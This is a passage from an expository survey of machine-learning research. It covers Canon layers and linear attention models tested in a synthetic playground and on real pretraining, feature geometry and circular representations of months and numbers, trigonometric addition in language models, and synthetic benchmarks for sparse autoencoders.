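| Depo | Follow up to 16 links along a cycle | Multi-hop retrieval |
| Brevo | List everything an item depends on, in a valid order | Tracking many dependencies at once |
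| Capo | Recall facts from 50,000 to 2 million invented biographies | Storing knowledge |
| Mano | Work out nested sums with up to 16 operations | Manipulating stored knowledge |
| Lano | Write sentences that obey an ambiguous grammar | Hierarchical structure |

A Depo problem lists the links of a cycle in random order, such as C→A, B→D, A→B, D→C, and asks which item comes a given number of steps after another. In this example, the item three steps after A is C, reached through B and D. The cycles used in the task have up to 375 items. In a harder version, each item's name is five to seven tokens long, so a single link takes 10 to 14 tokens.

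Mano uses arithmetic to test stored knowledge, since the model has to learn the tables for addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 23 during training. To solve (3 × 9) + (5 − 7), it has to look up 3 × 9 = 4, then 5 − 7 = 21, then 4 + 21 = 2. The grammar in Lano has only three symbols, so a short stretch of a sentence rarely reveals which rules produced it.

Most of the models have 8 or 12 layers and fewer than 100 million parameters, although those for the knowledge task go up to 500 million. On each task, every architecture trains on the same data for the same number of steps, and its score is the best over several learning rates. The scores therefore measure how quickly an architecture learns a skill, not whether it could ever learn it. The data also contain many easy problems. A model that has to follow 16 links has practised on one, two and three links, and ordinary web text may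 not offer these easier versions.

### A weighted sum over four tokens

If h_t is the vector at position t, a Canon layer replaces it with

h′_t = h_t + w_0 ⊙ h_t + w_1 ⊙ h_{t−1} + w_2 ⊙ h_{t−2} + w_3 ⊙ h_{t−3}

The model learns the vectors w_0 to w_3 and uses the same ones at every position, so the sum is a very short convolution. A Transformer block can contain up to four Canon layers: one before attention, one on the queries, keys and values, one before the MLP, and one inside the MLP. In models with billions of parameters, all four together add at most 0.15% to the parameter count.

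Canon layers can take over the first step of an induction head by copying information about each token into the next position, which leaves attention free for other work. Several recurrent architectures already had a short convolution, but usually only inside the recurrent layer.

### Predictions from the small models

Canon layers made Transformers two to four times better at following links. In one version of Depo, the ordinary model almost always failed at four links, while the model with Canon layers correctly answered more than half of the eight-link questions. Canon layers also let the model solve problems about 30% larger on Brevo and Mano and store 10% to 15% more knowledge.

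Saving one attention layer cannot explain such a large gain in depth. When Allen-Zhu put Canon layers only in the first block, most of the gain disappeared. In some runs, models with and without Canon layers learned to follow one link equally fast and differed only at greater depth. Allen-Zhu proposes that models learn to follow one link first, then two, then more, and that each stage requires changes to what lower layers compute at earlier tokens. Canon layers would give the training signal a direct route to those tokens. The learning curves fit this explanation, but Part 4.1 does not trace the training signal.

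The playground also produced predictions about linear models, whose memory has a fixed size. Gated linear attention (GLA) is the simplest of the three that Allen-Zhu studied. It updates a memory matrix S with each token's key k_t and value v_t:

S_t = S_{t−1} Diag(α_t) + v_t k_tᵀ

Gated DeltaNet first checks what the memory already returns for the key, then writes only a correction:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − α_t S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ

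Here α_t controls forgetting and β_t controls how strongly the model writes. Suppose the memory returns 3 for some key of length 1, the new value is 5, and nothing is forgotten. GLA adds the new value and then returns 8. With β_t close to 1, Gated DeltaNet adds only the missing 2 and returns about 5. The third model, Mamba2, uses a more elaborate update.

In the playground, this extra machinery mattered little once every model had Canon layers. GLA could then follow four links, up from one without any short convolution. It roughly matched Gated DeltaNet on most tasks, though not on Mano, and it beat Mamba2 on Brevo. All three stored about 40% more knowledge than Transformers but could follow only a half to a quarter as many links, apparently because they lost accuracy when they stored or retrieved a link and the errors multiplied with each further step. They had enough memory, since one of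 the Depo problems takes fewer than 1,700 bits to write down and Mamba2's memory held about 1.2 million numbers.

### Sixty-four runs on real text

Allen-Zhu had released the results of the larger test by December 2025 and later wrote them up as Part 4.2. The paper covers 16 Transformers and 48 linear models, all trained from scratch, with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters. The models were trained on one trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, except for some of the smallest Transformers, which were trained on two trillion. Nemotron-CC is a collection of web pages that Nvidia filtered and partly rewrote with language models, so the "real" text in this test is partly synthetic.

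The table compares Transformers with and without Canon layers. The average covers 13 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. The last column shows how much earlier the Canon model reached the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and problem solving.

| Parameters and training tokens | Average without Canon | Average with Canon | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 | 58.9 | 25% |
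| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 | 58.7 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 | 63.8 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 | 67.7 | 28% |

The gains range from 0.8 to 1.5 points. A poorly tuned baseline does not explain them, since the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's own Transformer of the same size on the same data. The saving at 8 billion parameters, which the paper rounds to 30%, is fairly robust. Smoothing the curves or moving the target score by a point keeps it between about 26% and 34%, while the same changes move the smallest model's estimate between 21% and 46%.

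The Canon models also use rotary position encoding, which gives attention information about the distance between tokens, on only a quarter of each head's dimensions. Allen-Zhu chose this because it had worked best in the playground. The gains come from the combination, so the large runs cannot show how much Canon layers contribute alone.

### The simplest linear model catches up

To compare the linear models fairly, Allen-Zhu gave all three the same memory size and divided their parameters the same way. GLA and Gated DeltaNet also got a smaller output gate, the part that rescales what a layer passes on. The original gate could take up a third of the layer's parameters, so shrinking it freed parameters for other uses. All three models already had a short convolution inside the recurrent layer, so Allen-Zhu added Canon layers only at the other three places.

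| Parameters | GLA, without → with Canon | Gated DeltaNet | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 56.9 → 59.7 | 58.0 → 59.4 | 58.1 → 58.1 |
| 3 billion | 63.0 → 64.2 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 62.4 → 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 67.6 → 68.0 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 67.3 → 67.2 |

On the same 13 benchmarks, GLA with Canon layers comes within 0.3 points of Gated DeltaNet at every size. At 8 billion parameters this is weak evidence, because the two were only 0.4 points apart before GLA had Canon layers. The training curves are more convincing, because GLA's loss stayed above Gated DeltaNet's at every size until the extra Canon layers were added, and then the two curves almost coincided. But Gated DeltaNet still led by about one point on MMLU at 3 and 8 billion parameters.

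To match the other models in the comparison, Allen-Zhu halved the number of recurrent layers in Mamba2 and added MLPs. The result therefore applies to this modified version, not to Mamba2 as published.

### Birth years in unrelated text

When given Canon layers, GLA and Gated DeltaNet scored higher than the Transformers on average across 13 benchmarks, but these benchmarks mostly test what a model has stored in its parameters. To test retrieval from the input, Allen-Zhu wrote five sentences giving five people's birth years, scattered them through unrelated Wikipedia text, and asked for one of the years.

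Without the extra text, every model scored at least 99%. With 500 tokens of it, the Transformers stayed at 99.5% or higher, while the linear models fell to between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, both 8-billion-parameter Transformers remained above 97%, while no linear model exceeded 73.3%, even though most of the linear models had trained on longer contexts than the Transformers. Canon layers generally helped GLA and Gated DeltaNet on this task but left them far behind the Transformers, so they are at best a partial remedy for the weakness seen in the multi-query recall task.

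A popular retrieval test did not detect the problem. It hides a sentence about a "magic number" in a long text, and all the models scored above 99% with 500 tokens of text. Unlike a birth year in a Wikipedia passage, such a sentence stands out from its surroundings, which probably makes it easy to keep in memory.

The two-hop task adds one step. Three sentences give people's birth years, and three more link other people to the first three. For example, if Ana was born in 1987 and Dev was born in the same year as Ana, the model has to give Dev's birth year. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3%. Even without unrelated text, every model stayed within 5 points of that level except the 8-billion-parameter Transformers, which reached about 50%. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, they lost most of this advantage. All of these models had only been pretrained. The scores don't measure how well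 commercial assistants would do, since those receive much more training, often on reasoning problems.

### Seven predictions

Allen-Zhu lists seven findings from the playground and says whether each was visible on real text. The verdicts in the last column of the table are somewhat stricter than the paper's.

| Finding in the playground | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3–8 billion parameters, 1–2 trillion tokens | Verdict |
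|---|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve Transformers | Not visible | Visible in every comparison | Confirmed, for the combined recipe |
| With Canon layers, reduced position encoding works better on longer texts | Visible | Visible, but not tested separately | Partly confirmed at the larger scale |
| Canon layers help GLA most, then Gated DeltaNet, then Mamba2 | Not visible | Visible in training loss | Partly confirmed |
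| GLA with Canon layers matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2 | Matches, but within the noise | Visible | Confirmed on the benchmark average |
| A smaller output gate improves GLA and Gated DeltaNet | Not visible | Visible in unpublished runs | Not open to checking |
| Linear models are poor at retrieval | Visible, but less clearly | Visible | Confirmed |
| Linear models learn multi-hop retrieval more slowly | Not visible | Not visible | Unconfirmed |

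The large runs compare an ordinary Transformer with one that has both Canon layers and reduced position encoding. With 5,000 tokens of background, longer than anything in training, the ordinary models found at most 2.6% of the birth years, while the modified models found between 27% and 70%. Either change could have caused the difference. The smaller experiment tested the two changes separately, so the finding about position encoding has some support on real text, but only at 1.3 billion parameters.

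According to the paper, the ranking of the linear models by how much they benefit is confirmed at every size. Training loss shows this ranking throughout, but on the benchmark average at 3 billion parameters, Mamba2 gained 1.2 points, as much as GLA and more than twice as much as Gated DeltaNet.

The smaller output gate has the least evidence to support it. Part 4.1 did not report the playground experiments behind the change, and Part 4.2 does not report the runs on real text that compared the old and new gates.

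The list also leaves out a prediction that failed. Part 4.1 states that adding Canon layers never hurts a linear model. At 1.3 billion parameters, adding them to Mamba2 lowered its MMLU score by 2 to 3 points throughout the second half of training, which Allen-Zhu calls a genuine regression. The model's average across 13 benchmarks did not change, so the harm was limited.

### When a missing difference means little

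The larger runs show that Canon layers help Transformers on real text, though a reader could reasonably have concluded otherwise from the experiment with 100 billion tokens. The architecture was the same, but the larger runs used more tokens and a better corpus, and Allen-Zhu cannot say which of these made the difference visible.

Noise explains the earlier result. If one architecture is one point better than another, and repeated runs of either have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The worse architecture then scores higher about 24% of the time. With eight runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.5 points, and the worse architecture scores higher only about 2% of the time. In Part 4.1, scores on single benchmarks varied between seeds by more than the benefit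 that Canon layers later showed.

The runs with 100 billion tokens were noisy, but they could detect large differences, since they showed that GLA was clearly worse without any short convolution. They therefore ruled out a large benefit from Canon layers on ordinary benchmarks, and the later gains were indeed small. Canon layers helped in both the playground and real pretraining, but a model that follows two to four times as many links in the playground was not dramatically better at reading and answering questions.

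More runs would not help with the two-hop task, because nearly all models are guessing. On the magic-number test, nearly all models get full marks. A test is useful only if at least some models score between those extremes.

Allen-Zhu concludes that the playground detects differences between architectures that real training misses. The evidence supports this for Canon layers in Transformers, because a more sensitive experiment on real text later found the difference. The argument is circular for multi-hop retrieval, because it assumes that Transformers and linear models trained on real text differ, and so far the only evidence for that comes from the playground. The playground's prediction could be false for real text, for instance because models learn to follow links differently when they train on varied language.

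The scores at 8 billion parameters are weak evidence for it, since only Transformers scored above chance. With 1,000 questions per test, the gap between 50% and 33% is far too large to come from the choice of questions, but it could still depend on the training run, and it nearly vanished with more text. There is also no sign yet that Canon layers deepen reasoning on real text, although this was their most striking effect in the playground. They raised Transformers' scores by 4 to 10 points on BabiLong, which hides short reasoning problems in irrelevant text, but that benchmark is noisy and also rewards better retrieval.

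The playground compares how fast architectures learn a skill from plentiful examples. Web text may contain too few two-hop examples for any model to learn the skill. A fair test would add two-hop examples to real pretraining text until some models succeed, then check whether Transformers need fewer than other architectures.

### One author and one seed

Allen-Zhu built the playground, designed the Canon layers, wrote the birth-year tests and also ran the experiments on real text. He has published the code, training recipes and results of all 64 runs, which makes errors easier to find, but only the Transformers' weights are public. Repeating the largest runs would be expensive.

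That cost is also why the runs vary the learning rate instead of the random seed. Each Transformer setting has two learning rates, which gives eight matched pairs, and the Canon model had the higher benchmark average in all eight. If each pair were an independent coin toss, this would happen by chance once in 256 times. The pairs are not independent, because runs of the same size share a seed, but the result is still hard to attribute to luck. Gaps of a few tenths of a point between linear models are much less reliable. The benchmark averages also use each model's best learning rate for each task, so one average can combine results from several runs.

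The public record does not establish that the playground's prediction of a match between GLA and Gated DeltaNet came before the result. According to the Allen-Zhu extended abstract of Part 4.1, the version that conference reviewers read covered Transformers, GLA and Mamba2. A later version added Gated DeltaNet to the playground, but that version already mentions preliminary results from the large runs, including the match.

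Outside evidence is sparse. Forgather's *Canon Layer Experiments*, part of a software project's documentation, uses models with only 4 million parameters, too few to test the findings from the large runs. Inkling, an open model with 975 billion parameters from Thinking Machines Lab, also contains short convolutions. Raschka, who has examined its design, would still like to see controlled experiments that remove them. Without such experiments, the presence of the convolutions shows only that the developers thought them worthwhile.

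### Rankings and circuits

The results support using the playground to compare architectures, within limits, but they do not show that circuits found in its small models also exist in large ones. Allen-Zhu left interpretability out of Part 4.1, apart from a remark about early probing of Depo models. That probing suggested that the models mark whether a token begins or ends a link and process the whole cycle before the first question. Nobody has reported looking for the same strategy in the 8-billion-parameter models, which can barely follow two links.

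An architecture can also do better in both settings for different reasons. Canon layers may raise scores in the playground mainly by speeding up the learning of long chains, and on web text by joining the pieces of a word or recognizing common phrases. Similarly, two models can reach the same loss by different computations, so the near-identical loss curves of GLA and Gated DeltaNet don't establish Allen-Zhu's inference that Gated DeltaNet's corrections mostly mix nearby tokens.

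If Canon layers take over the first step of induction, models that have them should depend less on attention heads that attend to the previous token. Researchers could test this directly on the released Transformers by measuring those heads in each matched pair, removing them, and checking whether the Canon model loses less of its ability to complete repeated sequences. They could then run the same test on small models from the playground.

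## The geometry of features when the data are correlated

Induction heads and Canon layers move information between positions, but researchers also study how a model arranges information within the vector at a single position. Many of their ideas come from a toy experiment that used no language. The features in that experiment (the properties of the input that the network represents) mostly occur independently. Words in real text are correlated. For example, "December" makes "Christmas" more likely. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with words from Wikipedia and found arrangements that independent features do not produce.

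### Three features in two dimensions

If w_i is the direction that the small network in *Toy Models of Superposition* gives to feature i when it squeezes M features into N dimensions, its output for that feature is

f′_i = ReLU(‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i)

The first term comes from the feature itself. The sum is interference from other active features whose directions are not at right angles to w_i.

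Suppose there are three features and two dimensions. The network can give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two, so that the dot product of any two directions is −0.5. If the offsets b_i are zero and each feature is either 0 or 1, the network produces these outputs:

| Active features | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
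| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When only one feature is active, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. Errors occur only when two or more features are active at once. The network could instead give two features a dimension each and always output the average value for the third. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, the triangle has the lower expected error whenever p is below one third. At p = 5%, its error is about a twelfth of the alternative's.

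This is superposition, and it depends on both sparse features and the ReLU. A network without the ReLU never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. It does the same as principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. A ReLU network with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance stored only the two most important when features were often active. When features were inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% inactivity, it stored all five as a pentagon.

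In a larger network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed small groups with regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedrons. Features in different groups were at right angles, so they did not interfere with each other. The researchers thought this geometry might be "too elegant to be true" and partly specific to the toy model.

### Features that occur together

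Suppose instead that features 1 and 2 always occur together. The network can represent both with the same vector, with a squared length of 0.5. Their dot product is then also 0.5, so each feature's output is 0.5 from itself plus 0.5 from interference by the other, which adds up to the correct value of 1. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 would give the same outputs, but they would take up two dimensions instead of one and have twice the total squared length.

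The shared direction causes errors when one feature occurs without the other. When feature 1 occurs alone, both outputs are 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The ReLU can't correct this because the two outputs are always equal. If exactly one feature occurs in a fraction q of the samples, the average error is q/2, so sharing is worthwhile only when q is small.

*Toy Models of Superposition* tested sets of features that were always active together. Where possible, the networks placed the features of a set at right angles. When space was short, they placed them side by side, which makes the interference positive, and when it was shorter still, they merged them into one direction. With three pairs in two dimensions, no pair merged if each was active less than about 5% of the time, and all three merged if each was active more than about 25% of the time.

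Networks in the original study had therefore already learned to use positive interference. The paired features were active at the same time, but each took its own random value between 0 and 1. If the values were 0.8 and 0.2, a shared direction would return 0.5 for both. Prieto and colleagues point out that merging the paired features made them indistinguishable in that experiment.

Real text has correlations among thousands of words, which could make it much more useful for features to share dimensions. If the data vary in only N directions, a linear network can reconstruct all M features exactly using feature vectors whose squared lengths sum to N. A network that relies on the ReLU to filter out interference needs a squared length of about 1 per feature, or about M in total.

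### Words from Wikipedia

Prieto and colleagues call their version Bag-of-Words Superposition. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, leaving out common function words. The training set has about 1.6 million samples, each recording only which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This keeps the correlations between words but discards their order. The researchers still know the true features, because the features are the words.

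They first trained the network on 12 artificial "months", where neighbouring months tended to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the months in a circle, as PCA would. With six to ten dimensions, it formed opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference, as in the original toy model. With 12 dimensions, each month had its own dimension, leaving no visible structure. The same data can therefore produce different geometries, depending on the network's number of dimensions.

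On the Wikipedia data, a network with 200 dimensions grouped words with related meanings into clusters, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Weight decay favors these clusters because shared directions reconstruct correlated words with smaller weights.

The real months also formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. January occurs with February and December more often than with August, and PCA on the month data gives the same circle without a network. A linear decoder could recover the months from the network's internal vector with an R² of 0.98 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average). A flat circle has only two dimensions, too few to recover twelve separate words this accurately, so the circle must be only the most prominent part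 of the arrangement. A three-dimensional plot shows a wave in the circle.

"Beatles" shows how a word's reconstruction can depend on context. The network hardly reconstructed it when it was the only word in the input, but on real samples its R² was above 0.5. In 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. When related words occurred without it, a negative offset and the ReLU usually kept the output near zero. The network can therefore use helpful interference and filter out harmful interference for the same word. As in the two-feature example, the drawback is that the network reconstructs such a word poorly in an unusual context.

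Prieto and colleagues call a word's superposition linear if its direction overlaps with others but a linear decoder can still recover it, and non-linear if recovery requires something like a ReLU. In a network with 800 dimensions and an R² threshold of 0.5, 522 words were in linear superposition and 4,073 in non-linear superposition. The other 5,405 presumably fell below the threshold.

These counts are weaker evidence for helpful interference than the "Beatles" result. The 522 words are the most frequent, and with 800 dimensions the network had room to give each nearly its own dimension. Words represented this way would still count as being in superposition, because directions in a trained network are almost never exactly perpendicular. The ReLU is still necessary for most of the words that the network represents well, as the original account predicts.

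How wide a network can get before a group of words loses its arrangement depends partly on how common the words are. As the researchers widened the network, the months moved towards right angles while the rarer Roman numerals stayed in an ordered pattern. Even words with an R² below 0.3 fell into sensible clusters. A meaningful position therefore doesn't show that a network represents a word accurately, because the position may reflect only which other words it appears with.

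The experimenters also partly choose how strong the correlations are, because samples that cover more text share more structure. A linear decoder can then reproduce more of the network's output. The main results still held for a second corpus, OpenWebText, with samples half as long.

The more serious limit is that this network is an autoencoder, which reproduces its input, whereas a language model predicts the next token and transforms what it has read over many layers. The network's features are also single words, while a language model may represent grammar, topics or the task in a prompt. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, but they trained it to list the words that had appeared so far, which is still a form of reconstruction. They also suggest using the word data to test sparse autoencoders, since the true features are known.

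### The months in language models

Other researchers had found that the representations of months and weekdays in large language models form circles. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain these circles with a regularity in real text. How often two months occur near each other, relative to chance, depends mainly on the number of months between them.

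In a table of these co-occurrence values, each month's row is then the previous month's row shifted by one place. The main patterns in any such table are sine and cosine waves around the year. Word embeddings, which are vectors that simple models learn from co-occurrence counts, use the strongest patterns as their coordinates. The strongest is the slowest wave, with one cycle per year, so month k has the coordinates

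(cos(2πk/12), sin(2πk/12))

up to a constant factor. These twelve points form a circle, and faster waves add smaller ripples to it. The predicted shape agrees well with embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the internal vectors of a large language model.

Karkada and colleagues also removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, and found that the circle survived in embeddings of moderate dimension. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the time of year and so still indicate where each month belongs. The artificial data with 12 months lack these words, so they reproduce the circle without much of what supports it in real text.

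Nobody retrained a large language model on altered text, so the evidence for these models is that the predicted shapes match the observed ones. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) generalize the explanation beyond months to other kinds of symmetry. They use it to reproduce a spherical arrangement of stars and other celestial objects that researchers had found in language models.

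### Circles that the task requires

Circles can also form when the data contain no correlations. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12. If the months are numbered on a clock dial, August is at 8, or 240 degrees. Moving six months ahead adds half a turn, or 180 degrees, which gives 420 degrees. This is the same position as 60 degrees, or February.

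The network first represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), for several frequencies w = 2πk/113. It then combines the two inputs with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score that is close to a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the frequencies w. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. With only one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct one. The network mainly used five frequencies, and the best wrong answers differ between them, so the sum is clearly highest at the correct answer. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

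Prieto and colleagues trained a similar network without attention. No pair of numbers occurred more than once in the data, so the circles could not reflect which numbers tend to occur together. The task requires sine and cosine values, which form a circle when plotted against each other. When they kept only the directions for these values and replaced the rest of the embedding with its average, accuracy fell from 100% to 94%. When they removed only these directions, accuracy fell to 3%, compared with about 1% for guessing.

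They propose checking whether a group of features occurs together in the data before explaining how the features are arranged. If the features do occur together, compression may have produced the arrangement. If they don't, the arrangement may exist because the model needs the values for a calculation. The check is harder to apply to a language model, where numbers and months have strong correlations and are also used in calculations.

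### Addition in language models

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, three models trained on general text. Their accuracy on sums of two numbers below 100 ranged from 77% to 98%. All three represented a number by its size plus sines and cosines with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, a shape Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalized helix. These periods suit decimal numbers because a period of 10 tracks the last digit and a period of 2 tracks whether the number is even.

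To test whether GPT-J used the helix, the researchers changed one number in a sum, then restored the original number's internal vector. Restoring it at the best layer raised the logit of the original answer by 8.3. Inserting only the fitted helix raised the logit by 7.2, compared with 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no relevant effect.

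Attention heads in GPT-J move the two helices to the last token. There, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. This closely resembles the toy mechanism, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the sines and cosines. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama than in the other two models.

Periodic number representations may have a simpler origin than arithmetic. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in classical word embeddings, and in how often each number occurs in text. These patterns don't guarantee usable information. An LSTM had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same text, yet a linear classifier could not read a number's last digit from the LSTM's embeddings.

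To find out where the usable structure comes from, they trained transformers with 300 million parameters on altered versions of FineWeb-Edu. The table shows how often a linear classifier correctly identified the last digit of a number, with the published scores converted to accuracy.

| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| At most eight numbers per sequence | 79% |
| At most one number per sequence | 51% |
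| Numbers exchanged between sequences | 36% |
| Each number replaced by a random one with realistic frequencies | about 10% (chance) |

The periods were still visible in all five models. The usable structure depended on which words and other numbers appeared near each number, so the circles in a language model don't have to come from practice at addition. But arithmetic can also produce them. Fu and colleagues trained models only on sums, and when the numbers had up to nine digits, the models learned the structure almost perfectly. The tokenizer splits such numbers into groups of three digits, so the model has to add modulo 1,000. For example, if the last groups are 734 and 589, they add up to 1,323, so the model outputs the token 323 and carries 1. When every number fitted into a single token, the task was no longer modular and the classifier stayed near chance.

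The months are a good test of the toy mechanism in a language model, because they already form a circle and adding months is addition modulo 12. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" It answered 82% correctly for offsets of up to a year. The model first computed 6 + 8 = 14 with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, then converted 14 to February, rather than rotating around the circle of months.

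The researchers found this intermediate sum by copying part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another. When they copied the state for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the state for a months question into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Across such tests, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases and never gave a month. It therefore still distinguished 14 from 2, which would be the same point on a 12-month circle.

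Much of the calculation took place in 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total there. Removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the MLP left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and the outputs of each group add up to a vector whose angle encodes the sum for that period. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, many of the neurons read one number through one set of weights and the other through a second set, then multiply the results. This multiplication could supply the products in the trigonometric identities, but Feucht and colleagues did not show that it does.

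The toy network and Llama both use circular representations and add by angle, but for months Llama uses the periods of decimal numbers instead of a period of 12. Its circle of months could be a by-product of text statistics that plays no part in the addition. The circle might still help the model convert the sum into a month, since it appears at the last token only around layers 22 to 25, after the addition. Feucht and colleagues did not study that conversion, and they tested only Llama.

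## Synthetic activations for testing sparse autoencoders

Artificial data can replace a model's activations, the vectors it computes internally, rather than its training text. Researchers choose a set of features, build vectors from them without using a language model, and check whether an interpretability tool recovers the features. They most often test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) this way. A result transfers if it also holds for SAEs trained on a real model's activations.

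### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. An encoder computes a list of strengths f from an activation vector a, and a decoder turns them into an approximation â of the original vector:

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc),  â = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is called a latent, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent contributes. An SAE usually has many more latents than the vector has dimensions, but only a few should be active at once. The standard loss is

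‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalizes errors in reconstructing the vectors, and the second penalizes active latents. Researchers hope the total penalty is lowest when each of the model's own features has one latent.

Newer designs limit the active latents in other ways. TopK keeps the k strongest latents for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the input from only its first 128 latents, then its first 512, and so on, which pushes common, general concepts into the early latents.

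Researchers can measure how well an SAE reconstructs a real model's activations, but they have no list of the true features, so they use indirect tests to judge what it has learned. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, a widely used suite, includes several of these tests. Sparse probing measures how well one or a few latents detect a concept, such as the language of a text. RAVEL tests, for example, whether editing latents can change the country a model associates with Paris without changing the language. In automated interpretability, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict when the latent is active.

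### High scores for random networks

SAEs can score well on some of these tests even when the model they are trained on has little structure to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, descriptions of the latents predicted their activations about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

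The score does measure something, since it fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. But a latent that always responds to the same word is easy to describe, and a random network can produce one because it passes on differences between its input tokens. Most latents in the random copies responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while latents in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and Neuronpedia reports that SAEs on trained models generally score significantly higher.

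Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and made part of the SAE random. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). In one version, the decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. That left room for learning, because a direction could still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point, while the best match among purely random directions would be about 0.1. However, versions with a completely fixed encoder or decoder also remained competitive.

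### Building activations from known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, offer a test with an answer key. Their standard generator has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature has a random direction d_i of length 1, adjusted slightly to reduce overlap with the others. An activation vector is

a = Σ c_i d_i + b

where c_i is the strength of feature i and b is a constant vector. Most strengths are zero, and about 34 features are active at a time. The most common feature fires in about 40% of samples and the rarest in 0.05%. The rates follow a Zipf-like curve with an exponent of 0.5, compared with about 1 for words in text.

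To determine which features fire together, the generator draws correlated numbers from a Gaussian distribution, one per feature. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold, which is 1.645 for a feature that should fire 5% of the time. Two such features would fire together in 0.25% of samples if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.05, which is roughly typical for the benchmark, they fire together in about 0.31%.

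The generator also arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A feature can fire only if its parent does, just as an animal can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. Features with the same parent never fire together, and a child fires more strongly when its parent does. Trees are difficult for SAEs because they can lead to a failure called absorption, in which an SAE uses one fewer active latent by adding the "dog" direction to its "golden retriever" latent. The "dog" latent then stays silent for golden retrievers.

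Two settings are based on real models. The vectors have an average length of 28, as in layer 10 of Pythia-160M. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15, roughly what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate for a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Nobody knows how many features Gemma has, but the number has little effect on this similarity if their directions are random. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a million features would give an average similarity of about 0.10, and a trillion would give about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had no measurements on which to base the correlations or the shape of the trees.

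### Scoring against the true features

The SAEs in the benchmark have only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for real models probably have too few latents as well. The main scores are:

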